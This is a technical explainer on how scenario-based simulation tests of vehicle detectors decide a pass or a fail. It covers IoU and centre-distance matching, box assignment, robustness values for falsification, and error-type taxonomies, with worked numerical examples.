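# What counts as a detection failure in scenario-based testing of vehicle detectors

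## How a scenario-based test turns a detector's output into a pass or a fail

Scenario-based testing uses simulation to find a vehicle detector's mistakes. A detector is a neural network that takes a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of points measured by a laser scanner) and returns boxes around the cars and other road users in it. Engineers write a short program that describes a type of traffic situation. A simulator produces many variations of that situation and renders each one as an image for the detector to process. Because the simulator placed the cars, it can also compute the correct boxes. An automatic check compares the detector's boxes with the correct ones and marks each scene as a pass or a fail.

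A scenario-based test usually produces a set of failed scenes and a failure rate. Both depend on the pass-or-fail check as well as the detector, and whoever writes the check has a lot of freedom.

### From raw boxes to a final list

Every box that a detector returns has a class, such as "car" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several early studies of scenario-based testing used the small, now dated detector described in *SqueezeDet* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2016). For each candidate box, its network computes four numbers for position and size, one confidence score, and one probability per class. Training pushes the confidence score towards the probability that the box contains any object, multiplied by the overlap between the box and the true one. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The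 final score it returns is this confidence multiplied by the probability of the most likely class, so a candidate with confidence 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "car" gets a final score of 0.72.

The network generates tens of thousands of candidates per image. Most don't contain an object, and many cover the same car, so two filters usually reduce their number.

One step is to drop every box whose confidence score is below a threshold θ. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), which compares models that return object outlines instead of boxes, chooses θ by trying a range of values on a validation set and keeping the best.

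The other filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicate boxes. It takes the highest-scoring box, M, and compares every other box with it. The rule in *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a recent detector family, removes a box by setting its score to zero if its IoU with M reaches N_t, a limit that a person chooses in advance. Boxes with less overlap keep their scores. The procedure then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains.

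Suppose an image shows two cars, one partly behind the other, and the network produces four candidate boxes. Box 1 lies on the front car and scores 0.93. Box 2 also lies on the front car, scores 0.88, and has an IoU of 0.80 with box 1. Box 3 lies on the rear car, scores 0.62, and has an IoU of 0.45 with box 1. Box 4 lies on a bush, away from the others, and scores 0.30.

| Confidence threshold θ | Overlap limit N_t | Final list |
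|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | boxes 1 and 3: both cars |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | box 1: rear car missing |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | box 1: rear car missing |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | boxes 1, 3 and 4: both cars and the bush |

All four rows use the same network. In the third row, the suppression rule deletes a correct box because it can't distinguish a second box on one car from a first box on the car behind it. This case isn't unusual, since cars often overlap in images of traffic.

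Newer detectors can skip the suppression step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most detectors built from convolutional networks still rely on it, and presents one that avoids it by using an extra output branch that learns to give a single box per object. Detectors built on transformers generally don't need it either. In practice there is still a confidence threshold, so "the detector" in a test means the network together with its filter settings, and a failure may come from either.

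### Where the correct boxes come from

Human annotators draw the ground-truth boxes for photographs, while a simulator calculates them for its own images. The sample code in *Bounding boxes*, a tutorial for the open-source driving simulator CARLA, projects the eight corners of a vehicle's three-dimensional box into the camera image, then uses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points as the edges of a flat box.

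The sample code involves decisions as well as geometry. It keeps only vehicles within 50 m and in front of the camera, and when it exports the boxes to a file, it drops any that extend past the edge of the image. A car at 51 m is missing from the answer key, so if the detector finds it, a naive check will count the correct box as an error. The code also doesn't check whether anything blocks the camera's view, so a car entirely behind a bus still gets a full box. According to the tutorial, overlapping boxes need additional work.

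Scene-generation tools had a similar gap. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier versions of Scenic decided whether a car was visible by checking whether the corners of its bounding box fell inside the camera's field of view, so a car hidden behind a building counted as visible. Users building training sets had to discard the spurious images by hand. Scenic 3.0 traces rays from the camera to the object, which accounts for buildings and other cars that block the view.

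### The test loop

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, write the whole procedure as a chain of functions, and their notation is convenient. A scene is a list of features f: the weather, the time of day, and the model, colour, heading and position of each car. The renderer g turns the features into an image. The detector h turns the image into boxes. The evaluation function e compares those boxes with the ground truth and returns "correct" or "incorrect". The verdict on a scene is then

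$$e(h(g(f)))$$

(Strictly, e needs the ground-truth boxes as a second input. They also come from f, and the notation leaves this implicit.)

The features come from a scenario program. The language that Kim and colleagues used is Scenic, which Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, introduced for this purpose and which Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, extended to situations that unfold over time. A scene is one arrangement of objects. A scenario is a probability distribution over scenes, plus rules for how the cars in them behave if anything moves. Leaving out the line that loads the simulator's library, a scenario with a partly hidden car might look like this:

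```
ego = new Car
front = new Car ahead of ego by Range(8, 20)
rear = new Car beyond front by (Range(1.25, 2.75), Range(4, 10))
require (distance to rear) < 30
```

`ego` is the vehicle that carries the camera. `Range` draws a number at random, so each run gives different distances. The third line puts another car 4 to 10 m behind the front one, as seen from the camera, and a little to the side. Some draws place the rear car more than 30 m away, which violates the requirement in the last line, so Scenic discards them and draws again. By default, it also rejects scenes in which cars intersect or lie outside the camera's view. Fremont and colleagues found that reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts, which takes a few seconds.

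The sampled scene goes to the renderer. Early studies used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which had good graphics and 14 types of weather. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, instead of a simulator to create difficult surroundings for a car in an existing image. The detector then runs on the rendered image, e marks the output as a pass or a fail, and a search method picks the next scene.

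*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit that runs this loop around Scenic programs, has two kinds of sampler for picking scenes. Passive samplers ignore earlier results and either draw at random or step through the space of features in an even pattern. Active samplers use earlier results to move towards regions where the system did badly. The toolkit records failed scenes in an "error table", with one row per failure and one column per feature, so an engineer can look for what the rows have in common. In one failed scene, the image contained two cars and the network reported only one.

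The function e determines what the other three functions search for, though they get most of the attention in this literature. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, e gave each image a score that combined missed cars and wrong boxes, and passed the image if the score was high enough. For one scenario, 65.3% of images passed. The researchers then extracted rules describing where the detector did well. Among images that met a single condition on where the scene lay on the game's map, 89.4% passed. A different e would have changed some images' labels, and therefore the percentages and perhaps the rule.

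Whether a test counts wrong boxes as failures can change its result. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 generated images and tested it under different conditions. On sunny scenes at noon, its precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) was 85.7% and its recall (the share of cars it found) was 94.3%. On rainy scenes at midnight, precision dropped to 72.8%, while recall was still 92.8%. A test that counts only missed cars would show little difference between the two conditions, but one that also counts wrong boxes would show that the detector is clearly worse on rainy scenes at midnight. In another of their images, the network returned three boxes for a single car, so recall was perfect and precision was one third.

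### Falsification and robustness values

Falsification is the search for an input, called a counterexample, on which a system violates a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of the specification, so whoever writes the specification decides what counts as a failure. Falsification does not measure how likely a counterexample is on a real road. An active sampler favors scenes where failures are likely, so the share of failures among its scenes can be far higher than in ordinary traffic.

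A bare pass or fail gives an active sampler little to work with. If the first hundred scenes all pass, which of them came closest to failing? A robustness value answers this with a number: positive when a run meets the requirement, negative when it violates the requirement, and larger in size the wider the margin. Take the requirement that the ego vehicle stay more than 5 m from another car at all times. With d(t) for the distance at time t, the robustness value is

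$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 5$$

A run whose closest approach is 7 m has ρ = 2. If the closest approach is 5.5 m, ρ is 0.5, which makes similar scenes worth trying in the search. If it is 4 m, the run is 1 m below the 5 m limit, so ρ is −1 and the run is a counterexample.

Fremont and colleagues tested a simulated driving agent against this requirement, at junctions where a crossing car ran a red light. Of 2,000 runs on each of two maps, about 21% and 17% violated it. (The agent had no detector in it. Tests in which a detector's output steers the vehicle are called closed-loop.)

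If a requirement must hold at all times, the run's value is the minimum over time, because the worst moment determines the result. The maximum is used when something only has to happen eventually. For example, Vin and colleagues required a robot vacuum to clean more than a third of a room within five minutes. The value is based on the best coverage reached in that time, so a run that gets to 30% has a value of 0.30 − 0.33, or about −0.03.

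None of this determines how to measure the size of a violation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), which combines Scenic programs with 19 driving rules, reverses the sign of the score, so that positive is bad. For the rules on keeping clear of other vehicles, it offers two formulas, the largest shortfall during a run or the sum of all the shortfalls. Suppose one run comes 1 m too close at a single moment, and another comes 0.3 m too close at five moments. The first run is worse by the largest shortfall (1.0 against 0.3), but the second is worse by the sum (1.5 against 1.0). The choice of formula would therefore change where an active sampler searches.

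A tester evaluating a detector on a single image can't measure distance to other traffic, so they have to compute a score from the detector's bounding boxes. *AUTHENTICATION* records the detector's confidence in the car, which falls gradually as conditions get harder. It separately records the percentage of generated images on which detection fails, which still requires a definition of failure.

### One scene, before any rules

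For example, an image might show three cars. Car A is 12 m ahead in full view. Car B is behind A, which hides half of it. Car C is 90 m away and only a few pixels wide. The detector returns three boxes. The first fits A but is slightly too wide. The second fits the visible half of B. The third is an extra box that covers A's rear corner and a strip of empty road beside it. The detector returns no box for C.

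Did the detector fail? Before anyone can say, they have to settle the following:

1. How far off may a box be and still count as having found the car? The box on B covers only half of the ground-truth box, which includes the part behind A.
2. Is the extra box a second detection of A, an attempt at another car that landed in the wrong place, or a detection of something that does not exist?
3. How do results on single cars add up to a verdict on the scene? Is one missed car enough?
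4. Does the detector have to find B and C at all? If it does not, what happens to a box that lands on one of them anyway?
5. This is one frame. If the detector gets everything right a twentieth of a second later, does the error still count?
6. Would the ego vehicle have behaved any differently, by braking for the extra box, say, or by driving into a car it missed?
7. If nobody simulates the drive, should an error 12 m ahead weigh more than one at 90 m, and by how much?

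## Deciding whether a box matches a car

Detectors almost never return exactly the ground-truth box, so a test needs a rule for how much error to accept. A predicted box that satisfies the rule matches the car, and the car counts as found. If no box matches, the car counts as missed, even if a box covers most of it.

### Intersection over union

The most common rule uses IoU. For a predicted box P and a ground-truth box G, this is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

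$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,G)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(P\cup G)}$$

The tester chooses a threshold a, and P matches G if their IoU is at least a.

It's hard to picture what a threshold of 0.7 allows. Suppose P has the same size as G but lies to one side of it, by a fraction s of the width. If each box has an area of 1, they share an area of 1 − s and together cover 1 + s, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s=\frac{1-a}{1+a}$$

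The formula on the right gives the largest shift that a threshold a allows. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, seen from above, it works out as follows:

| Threshold | Largest shift, as a share of length or width | Lengthwise | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.50 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.79 m | 0.32 m |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.24 m | 0.09 m |

The rule is 2.5 times as strict sideways as lengthwise because the car is 2.5 times as long as it is wide. For a car driving ahead of the ego vehicle, a threshold of 0.7 allows an error of 0.79 m in its distance and 0.32 m in its position across the lane. If the car is crossing the road, the two limits swap.

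Errors in different directions also add up. A box shifted lengthwise and sideways by the same fraction s of the car's length and width shares (1 − s)² of its area with the car. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, the box can be off by up to 9% in each direction, or 0.42 m lengthwise and 0.17 m sideways. For three-dimensional boxes, an equal error in height lowers the limit to about 6% per direction.

In a camera image, IoU is calculated in pixels, so distant cars, which appear smaller, are harder to match. A box of the right size that is 2 pixels too far left has an IoU of 0.96 with a car 100 pixels wide, but only 0.67 with a car 10 pixels wide.

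An IoU threshold allows much larger distance errors in the image than seen from above. If a vehicle estimates a car's distance from the size of its image box, a centred box with sides 16% too short would put a car that is 20 m away at about 24 m, yet still have an IoU of 0.7. Seen from above, the same threshold allows an error of 0.79 m. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a detection that arrives half a second late. The box still overlaps the car well enough in the image, but the overlap seen from above is close to zero. A threshold therefore means little unless the tester states which view it applies to.

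### Thresholds in use

In the SqueezeDet experiments with Scenic, Fremont and colleagues counted a box as a detection if its IoU with a car was above 0.5, which they described as common practice. The threshold comes from an image-recognition contest of the 2000s, whose organisers set it low because human annotators don't agree exactly on where an object's edges are.

A simulator computes its boxes, so that reason no longer applies, but computed boxes can be systematically too large. The sample code described in Section 1 projects the corners of a car's three-dimensional box into the image, and those corners usually stick out beyond the bodywork. If the car's outline is 8% narrower and 10% shorter than the projected box, a detector whose box fits the outline exactly gets an IoU of 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.83, so it would fail on every such car at a threshold of 0.9.

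KITTI, a widely used benchmark of camera and lidar recordings from Karlsruhe, began with the same threshold. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012) required an overlap of more than 50%. The current rules, on cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, require 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, and group objects into three difficulty levels. According to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, KITTI also has separate rankings for three-dimensional boxes and for boxes seen from above.

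Whether a scene counts as a failure often depends on whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.7. A box 0.4 m to the side of our example car has an IoU of 0.64 measured from above, so it passes at 0.5 but makes the scene a counterexample at 0.7. A strict threshold makes more sense now than it did in 2012 because detectors have improved. ViKIENet, a 2025 detector that leads KITTI's image ranking for cars, reaches 98% average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) at the moderate difficulty level. With a detector that good, a search that accepts any box with an IoU above 0.5 may find few misplaced boxes.

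Even the wording of the threshold can change the result. In the scene at the end of section 1, car A hides half of car B, and the detector's box fits the visible half. If the ground-truth box covers all of car B, the IoU is exactly 0.5, which is a match under "at least 50%" but a miss under "more than 50%". Geiger and colleagues use both phrases in the same paper. Exact ties are rare in photographs, but a simulator can produce any number of half-hidden cars, and their scores will cluster around 0.5.

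### Matching by centre distance

nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, doesn't use overlap for matching at all. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, in *nuScenes*, measure the distance on the ground between the centre of the predicted box and the centre of the real object. They apply four limits, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and average the results.

One reason was that overlap combines errors in position, size and heading, which they wanted to measure separately. The other was that overlap penalizes position errors heavily for small objects. If a pedestrian's box is half a metre wide and the prediction is half a metre off to the side, the IoU is zero. This made it difficult to compare camera-only detectors, which often misjudge distance.

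The two rules disagree about many boxes. In the table, the car is again 4.5 m by 1.8 m, seen from above, and the predicted box is the same size as the car unless noted otherwise.

| Error in the predicted box | IoU | Match at 0.5? | Match at 0.7? | Centre-distance limits it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m to the side | 0.64 | yes | no | all four |
| 0.7 m too far away | 0.73 | yes | yes | 1, 2 and 4 m |
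| 2 m to the side | 0 | no | no | 4 m, and exactly on the 2 m limit |
| 3.5 m to the side | 0 | no | no | 4 m |
| Turned by 90° on the spot | 0.25 | no | no | all four |
| Right centre, but the size of a bus (12 m by 2.5 m) | 0.27 | no | no | all four |

The box 2 m to the side misses the car by 20 cm. The one 3.5 m to the side is about a full lane away, so a car directly in front of the ego vehicle would appear to be in the next lane. It would still count as found under the 4 m limit.

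For every box within 2 m of its object, Caesar and colleagues separately report the errors in position, size, heading and speed. A scenario-based test that uses only their matching step ignores these errors, so a bus-sized box on a small car would pass. Each scene also needs a single verdict, so the tester has to choose one distance limit instead of averaging over four, and 4 m is too generous for most purposes.

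Centre distance has an advantage over overlap in falsification. An active sampler needs a robustness value, and the obvious choice with overlap is ρ = IoU − a, where a is the IoU threshold. Once the boxes stop touching, ρ stays at −a, so the sampler gets the same value for a box that just misses the car as for one 30 m away. With a distance limit of 2 m and a centre distance of d metres, ρ = 2 − d keeps falling as the box moves away.

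### Giving each car one box

A threshold determines whether one box matches one car. Scenes with several cars also need a rule for pairing boxes with cars, or a detector could return ten boxes on one car and get credit for all of them.

Scoring programs usually match boxes to cars one-to-one, in order of confidence. The program starts with the most confident prediction and finds the unmatched car that the box fits best. If the fit reaches the threshold, the program matches the two, and no other box can match that car. It then moves on to the next most confident prediction. At the end, unmatched predictions count as false positives, and unmatched cars count as misses. Five good boxes on one car therefore give one match and four false positives.

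Geiger and colleagues used a different order and started with the pair of boxes that had the largest overlap. This can change the verdict on a scene. Suppose two cars overlap in an image. All the boxes have the same height. The left car runs from pixel 20 to pixel 120, and the right car from 75 to 175. The detector returns these two boxes:

| Predicted box | Pixels | Confidence | IoU with left car | IoU with right car |
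|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | 5 to 105 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Right box | 45 to 145 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and assignment by confidence, the right box is matched first, to the left car, which it fits slightly better than the right car. The left box then has no match, because the left car is taken and the box barely overlaps the right car. The result is one match, one false positive and one miss. With assignment by overlap, the left box is matched to the left car and the right box to the right car, so the scene passes.

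One box can't match two cars if the boxes are seen from above and the IoU threshold is above 0.5. A matching box shares more than half of its own area with the car, and it can't do that with two cars at once because real cars don't occupy the same ground.

Matching by centre distance can count a box on one car as a detection of the car beside it. For example, two cars are parked side by side with their centres 2.5 m apart, and a detector returns two boxes on the left car and none on the right one. With a limit of 4 m, one box matches the left car, and the other matches the right car because it is 2.5 m away. The scoring program then reports two cars found and no errors.

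### Different errors with the same IoU

IoU measures how much two boxes disagree, but not how. When one box contains the other, IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. A box that lies inside the car's outline and covers 60% of it therefore scores 0.6, and so does a box that contains the whole car but has 1.67 times its area. If the car is 4.5 m long and the small box has its full width, the box leaves 1.8 m of the car's length uncovered, and a planner might treat that space as free road, whereas the large box only makes the car look bigger than it is.

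*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) uses a stricter definition for pedestrian detectors, counting a detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. The large box passes and the small one fails. This definition can't replace the matching rule, though, because a box that fills the entire image contains every pedestrian in it.

IoU also ignores the direction of an error. Suppose the centre of a car is 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle, and the predicted box is half a metre too near or half a metre too far. The IoU is 0.8 in both cases. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that the distance between centres can't distinguish them either. But a box that is too far away doesn't cover the part of the car that the ego vehicle would hit first. Tanaka and colleagues regard this as the dangerous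 mistake, since a box that is too near generally makes the vehicle stop early.

IoU can also miss an error completely. If a detector gets a car's position and size right but reverses its heading by 180 degrees, the rectangle is the same and the IoU is 1. An oncoming car then looks like one that is driving away. Geiger and colleagues added a separate orientation score for this reason. For a heading error of Δ, each matched box earns

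$$\frac{1+\cos\Delta}{2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect heading, 0.5 for an error of 90 degrees and 0 for a reversed car.

Smaller heading errors are a problem for both matching rules. Tanaka and colleagues rotated the boxes of a large vehicle and a bicycle by 30 degrees. Both boxes failed at IoU thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but both got a perfect score for centre distance. Neither result suits both objects, because a 30-degree turn moves the end of a 12 m bus by about 3 m, possibly into another lane, but moves the end of a bicycle by less than half a metre. Tanaka and colleagues propose comparing the corners of the boxes instead.

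### How much a box must grow to cover the car

None of the usual thresholds comes from an analysis of what a vehicle needs to drive safely. In *Unaligned but Safe*, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) connect thresholds to safety by asking how much the vehicle must enlarge every predicted box, before planning its path, to guarantee that the box covers the whole car.

Their proof is for upright rectangles in a camera image, and it takes only a few steps. Suppose the IoU is at least a. The shared region then has at least a times the area of the two boxes together, and so at least a times the area of G. The shared region is itself an upright rectangle inside G. Its area is at least a share a of G's area, and neither its width nor its height can exceed G's, so each of them must be at least a times the corresponding side of G. If w is the width of the shared region, G is at most w/a wide.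 The part of G that sticks out on one side is therefore at most

$$\frac{w}{a}-w=\left(\frac{1}{a}-1\right)w$$

The predicted box is at least as wide as the shared region, so extending it on each side by (1/a − 1) times its own width is always enough. The same argument works for height. That is 100% of the width on each side at a threshold of 0.5, and 43% at 0.7. Since the box grows on both sides, its total width increases by a factor of

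$$k=\frac{2}{a}-1$$

which is 3 at 0.5 and 1.86 at 0.7.

Any smaller factor would be unsafe in some cases. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box covers only the left 70 pixels, at full height. The IoU is 0.7, and the box has to grow by 30 pixels, or 43% of its width, to reach the car's right edge.

At a threshold of 0.5, the guarantee could require a box 5.4 m wide for a car 1.8 m wide, which is wider than a normal traffic lane. A vehicle that enlarged every box this much would hardly be able to overtake.

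Schuster and colleagues also measured how much enlargement a real detector needed. They ran YOLOv5s, a small and now dated detector, on images from the CARLA simulator and looked at the width of cars.

| IoU at least | Factor that guarantees cover | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

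On average, a box had to grow by only 6 to 8% at the two lower thresholds, but the worst cases came much closer to the theoretical limit. These measurements use the detector's training images, so the factors are probably higher for new images.

The distance that planners usually keep from obstacles can replace part of the enlargement. Schuster and colleagues considered the largest car that German law allows, which appears 7.43 m wide when it stands diagonally across the view. With a buffer of 50 cm on each side, the enlargement factor at a threshold of 0.5 drops only from 3 to 2.87. At 0.9, a buffer of 82 cm is enough without any enlargement, but at 0.7 their formula gives a buffer of about 3.2 m, which no planner could keep in city traffic.

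For testing, the formula is most useful in reverse. If a vehicle enlarges its boxes by a factor of k, the required threshold is

$$a=\frac{2}{1+k}$$

A vehicle that makes its boxes 1.5 times as wide and high needs an IoU of at least 0.8. The safety argument assumes that the IoU never falls below this threshold, a, and falsification searches for scenes in which it does. A counterexample is therefore a scene that violates an assumption of the safety argument.

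The argument covers only boxes that are slightly off. It doesn't apply when the detector returns no box, and Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects and false positives to later work. A box can cover a car in the image and still give the wrong distance. The proof doesn't apply directly to boxes seen from above, because the overlap between two boxes with different headings isn't a rectangle.

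### Giving more weight to the near side

Another approach changes the score itself. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, keep the structure of IoU but give more weight to the parts of a car that are closer to the ego vehicle. ("EC" stands for ego-centric.) If r is the distance from the ego vehicle to a point on the car, and R is the distance to the car's centre, the weight of that point is

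$$\omega=\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The centre always has a weight of 1, nearer points have more and farther points less. The number α controls how strong the effect is, and with α = 0 the weights disappear. Writing A for ordinary area and W for weighted area, the score is

$$\text{EC-IoU}=\frac{W(P\cap G)}{W(G)+A(P)-A(P\cap G)}$$

The last two terms in the denominator together equal the area of the predicted box that lies outside the car. They keep a detector from getting a good score by predicting an enormous box.

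For a car 4 m long, straight ahead, a box of the right size that is 1 m off gets these scores (calculated with distance along the road only):

| Score | Box 1 m too near | Box 1 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| EC-IoU, α = 1, car at 10 m | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| EC-IoU, α = 4, car at 10 m | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| EC-IoU, α = 4, car at 50 m | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Switching to EC-IoU can both add and remove counterexamples. With α = 4 and the car at 10 m, the box that is too far away now fails at a threshold of 0.5, and the box that is too near now passes at 0.7. At 50 m the difference is small, because the front and back of the car are almost equally far away.

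Switching from plain IoU to EC-IoU can change which detector scores higher. Liao and colleagues compared two older camera detectors, SMOKE and PGD, on KITTI cars. With plain IoU, PGD had the higher average precision, 12.8 against 12.0. With EC-IoU, SMOKE led by 16.8 to 14.5. On nuScenes, all four detectors they tested scored clearly worse on trucks under EC-IoU. One lidar detector, SSN, fell from 0.74 to 0.61 on trucks but only from 0.74 to 0.73 on cars. Liao and colleagues suspect that the near side of a large vehicle is harder to cover properly.

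Some evidence also links the weighting to actual driving. Liao and colleagues (2026) used EC-IoU to train SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from sensor data, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. This supports using EC-IoU as a training signal, but it doesn't establish which α or threshold a tester should use for a pass-or-fail check. A related measure, *USC* (2022), has no α to choose because it requires the box to cover the car fully and be no farther away than the car.

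There is still a good case for plain IoU. It needs only two boxes, so the result doesn't depend on where the ego vehicle is, how fast it's going or which planner it uses. A team can replace its planner without rescoring old tests. Other researchers can compare the results with KITTI and with the Scenic experiments, provided the threshold and the view are the same. EC-IoU adds a parameter, and in the table above, the choice between α = 1 and α = 4 decides whether the box that is too far away passes at 0.5. EC-IoU also treats a box that is too near as a better mistake than one that is too far away, which is less clearly right for a vehicle on a motorway with a lorry close behind it.

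Plain IoU is therefore a reasonable default for matching, as long as the test also records the heading error and whether each box was too near or too far. Anyone who saves the boxes can rescore the same scenes later under another rule. The selection of scenes is harder to correct if an active sampler chose them using plain IoU, because it will have searched for boxes that are too near as much as for boxes that are too far.

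## Telling misses, false positives, duplicates and misplaced boxes apart

The matching step leaves some boxes without a car (false positives) and some required cars without a box (misses, or false negatives). With TP for the number of matches, FP for false positives and FN for misses, precision and recall are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

False positives and misses can each have very different causes. A false positive may be a second box on a car that already has one, a box placed too far from the car it belongs to, or a box on something else, such as a bush. A missed car may have had no box near it, or a good box whose score was slightly too low. Testers who count only false positives or only misses overlook some of these mistakes, and those who add the two counts together count others twice.

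### One misplaced box, two errors

The box 0.4 m to the side of the example car in Section 2 matches the car at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. If it is the only box in a scene with one car, raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the box a false positive and the car a miss, so precision and recall both drop from 100% to 0%.

The detector made one mistake, placing the box 0.4 m off, but this counts as two errors, a miss and a false positive. Returning no box would have counted only as a miss. Under a rule that adds up errors, the misplaced box therefore scores worse than no box.

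Raising the IoU threshold produces more of these pairs of errors, each made up of a miss and a false positive. For example, ten cars with one box each might have IoUs of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.55. There are no errors at a threshold of 0.5, six at 0.7 (three misses and three false positives) and sixteen at 0.9.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) measures this effect on a real detector, Mask R-CNN from 2017. Its toolbox corrects all errors of one type and records how many points the average precision (AP) rises. The table gives the results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

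| IoU threshold | AP | Gain from fixing misplaced boxes | Gain from removing boxes on background | Gain from fixing missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 | 49.7 | 18.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 55.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

At 0.9, misplaced boxes account for almost all of the error. The detector returns the same background boxes in all three rows, and removing them raises AP less at 0.9 only because AP is already so low.

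### Sorting errors by type

*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorts false positives into four groups. A localisation error is either a box that has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class, or a duplicate detection. The other groups are confusion with a similar object (such as a bus for a car), confusion with a dissimilar object, and confusion with background. The paper applies this scheme to two detectors that predate modern neural networks. Among the most confident false positives for cars, localisation errors made up 53% for one detector and 24% for the other, while confusion with background made up 20% and 33%. Two detectors with the same number of false positives could therefore be making quite different types of error.

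Bolya and colleagues built on this scheme. They gave duplicates their own type and added misses:

| Type | Condition | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | false positive, usually also a miss |
| Localisation | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of the right class | false positive, usually also a miss |
| Both | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of another class | false positive, usually also a miss |
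| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of the right class that a higher-scoring box has matched | false positive |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | false positive |
| Missed | no match, and no classification or localisation error explains it | miss |

*Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), which applies the scheme to underwater images, lists each of the first three types as both a false positive and a miss. The table includes "usually" because a misplaced box can land on a car that another box has already matched. That car isn't missed, so the misplaced box adds only a false positive.

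"Missed" is a much narrower category here than in an ordinary count of misses. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) ran two older detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on COCO and sorted every object without a matching detection by type of failure. Only 47% of these objects for Faster R-CNN and 52% for RetinaNet were classed as "missed". Another 42% and 40%, respectively, had a misplaced box, sometimes with the wrong class as well.

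The scheme is still in use for driving images. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, estimate the likely error type of each predicted box, weight it by its effect on AP, and use the result to choose images for retraining. In one comparison on driving scenes, another method chose images with more errors (8,642 per 100 images against 8,320), but the detector retrained on them scored 0.3 points lower. The scenes with the most errors are therefore not necessarily the most useful counterexamples for retraining.

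### Four names for the same box

Studies that search for failures often use their own definitions. *MultiTest* (2024) inserts computer models of cars into KITTI recordings and keeps the scenes that cause more serious errors. It defines a miss as a car that no predicted box touches, and a false detection as a box that touches no real car. A box with an IoU above 0 but no higher than 0.5 is a "location error". It counts only errors where the detector's confidence is above 0.5.

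In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) divide false positives into three types. A false positive is a scale error if the centre of its box is within 20% of the pedestrian's width and height from the true centre. It is a localisation error if the centre is further away but the IoU is at least 0.25, and a "ghost detection" otherwise. They argue that several boxes on one pedestrian disturb an automated vehicle less than boxes scattered at random, so they want to count ghost detections separately.

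The table applies all four schemes to an extra box that is the same size as a nearby car and lies to one side of it. Another box has already matched the car.

| Sideways shift, as a share of the car's width | IoU | Hoiem and colleagues | Bolya and colleagues | Feifel and colleagues | *MultiTest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | localisation | duplicate | scale error | no error |
| 50% | 0.33 | localisation | localisation | localisation | location error |
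| 70% | 0.18 | localisation | localisation | ghost | location error |
| 90% | 0.05 | background | background | ghost | location error |
| Clear of every car | 0 | background | background | ghost | false detection |

The scene at the end of Section 1 included a box that covered car A's rear corner and a strip of empty road. If the box covers 30% of A's width, it corresponds to the third row. Two of the schemes and *MultiTest* count it as a position error, and the other scheme counts it as a detection of something that doesn't exist.

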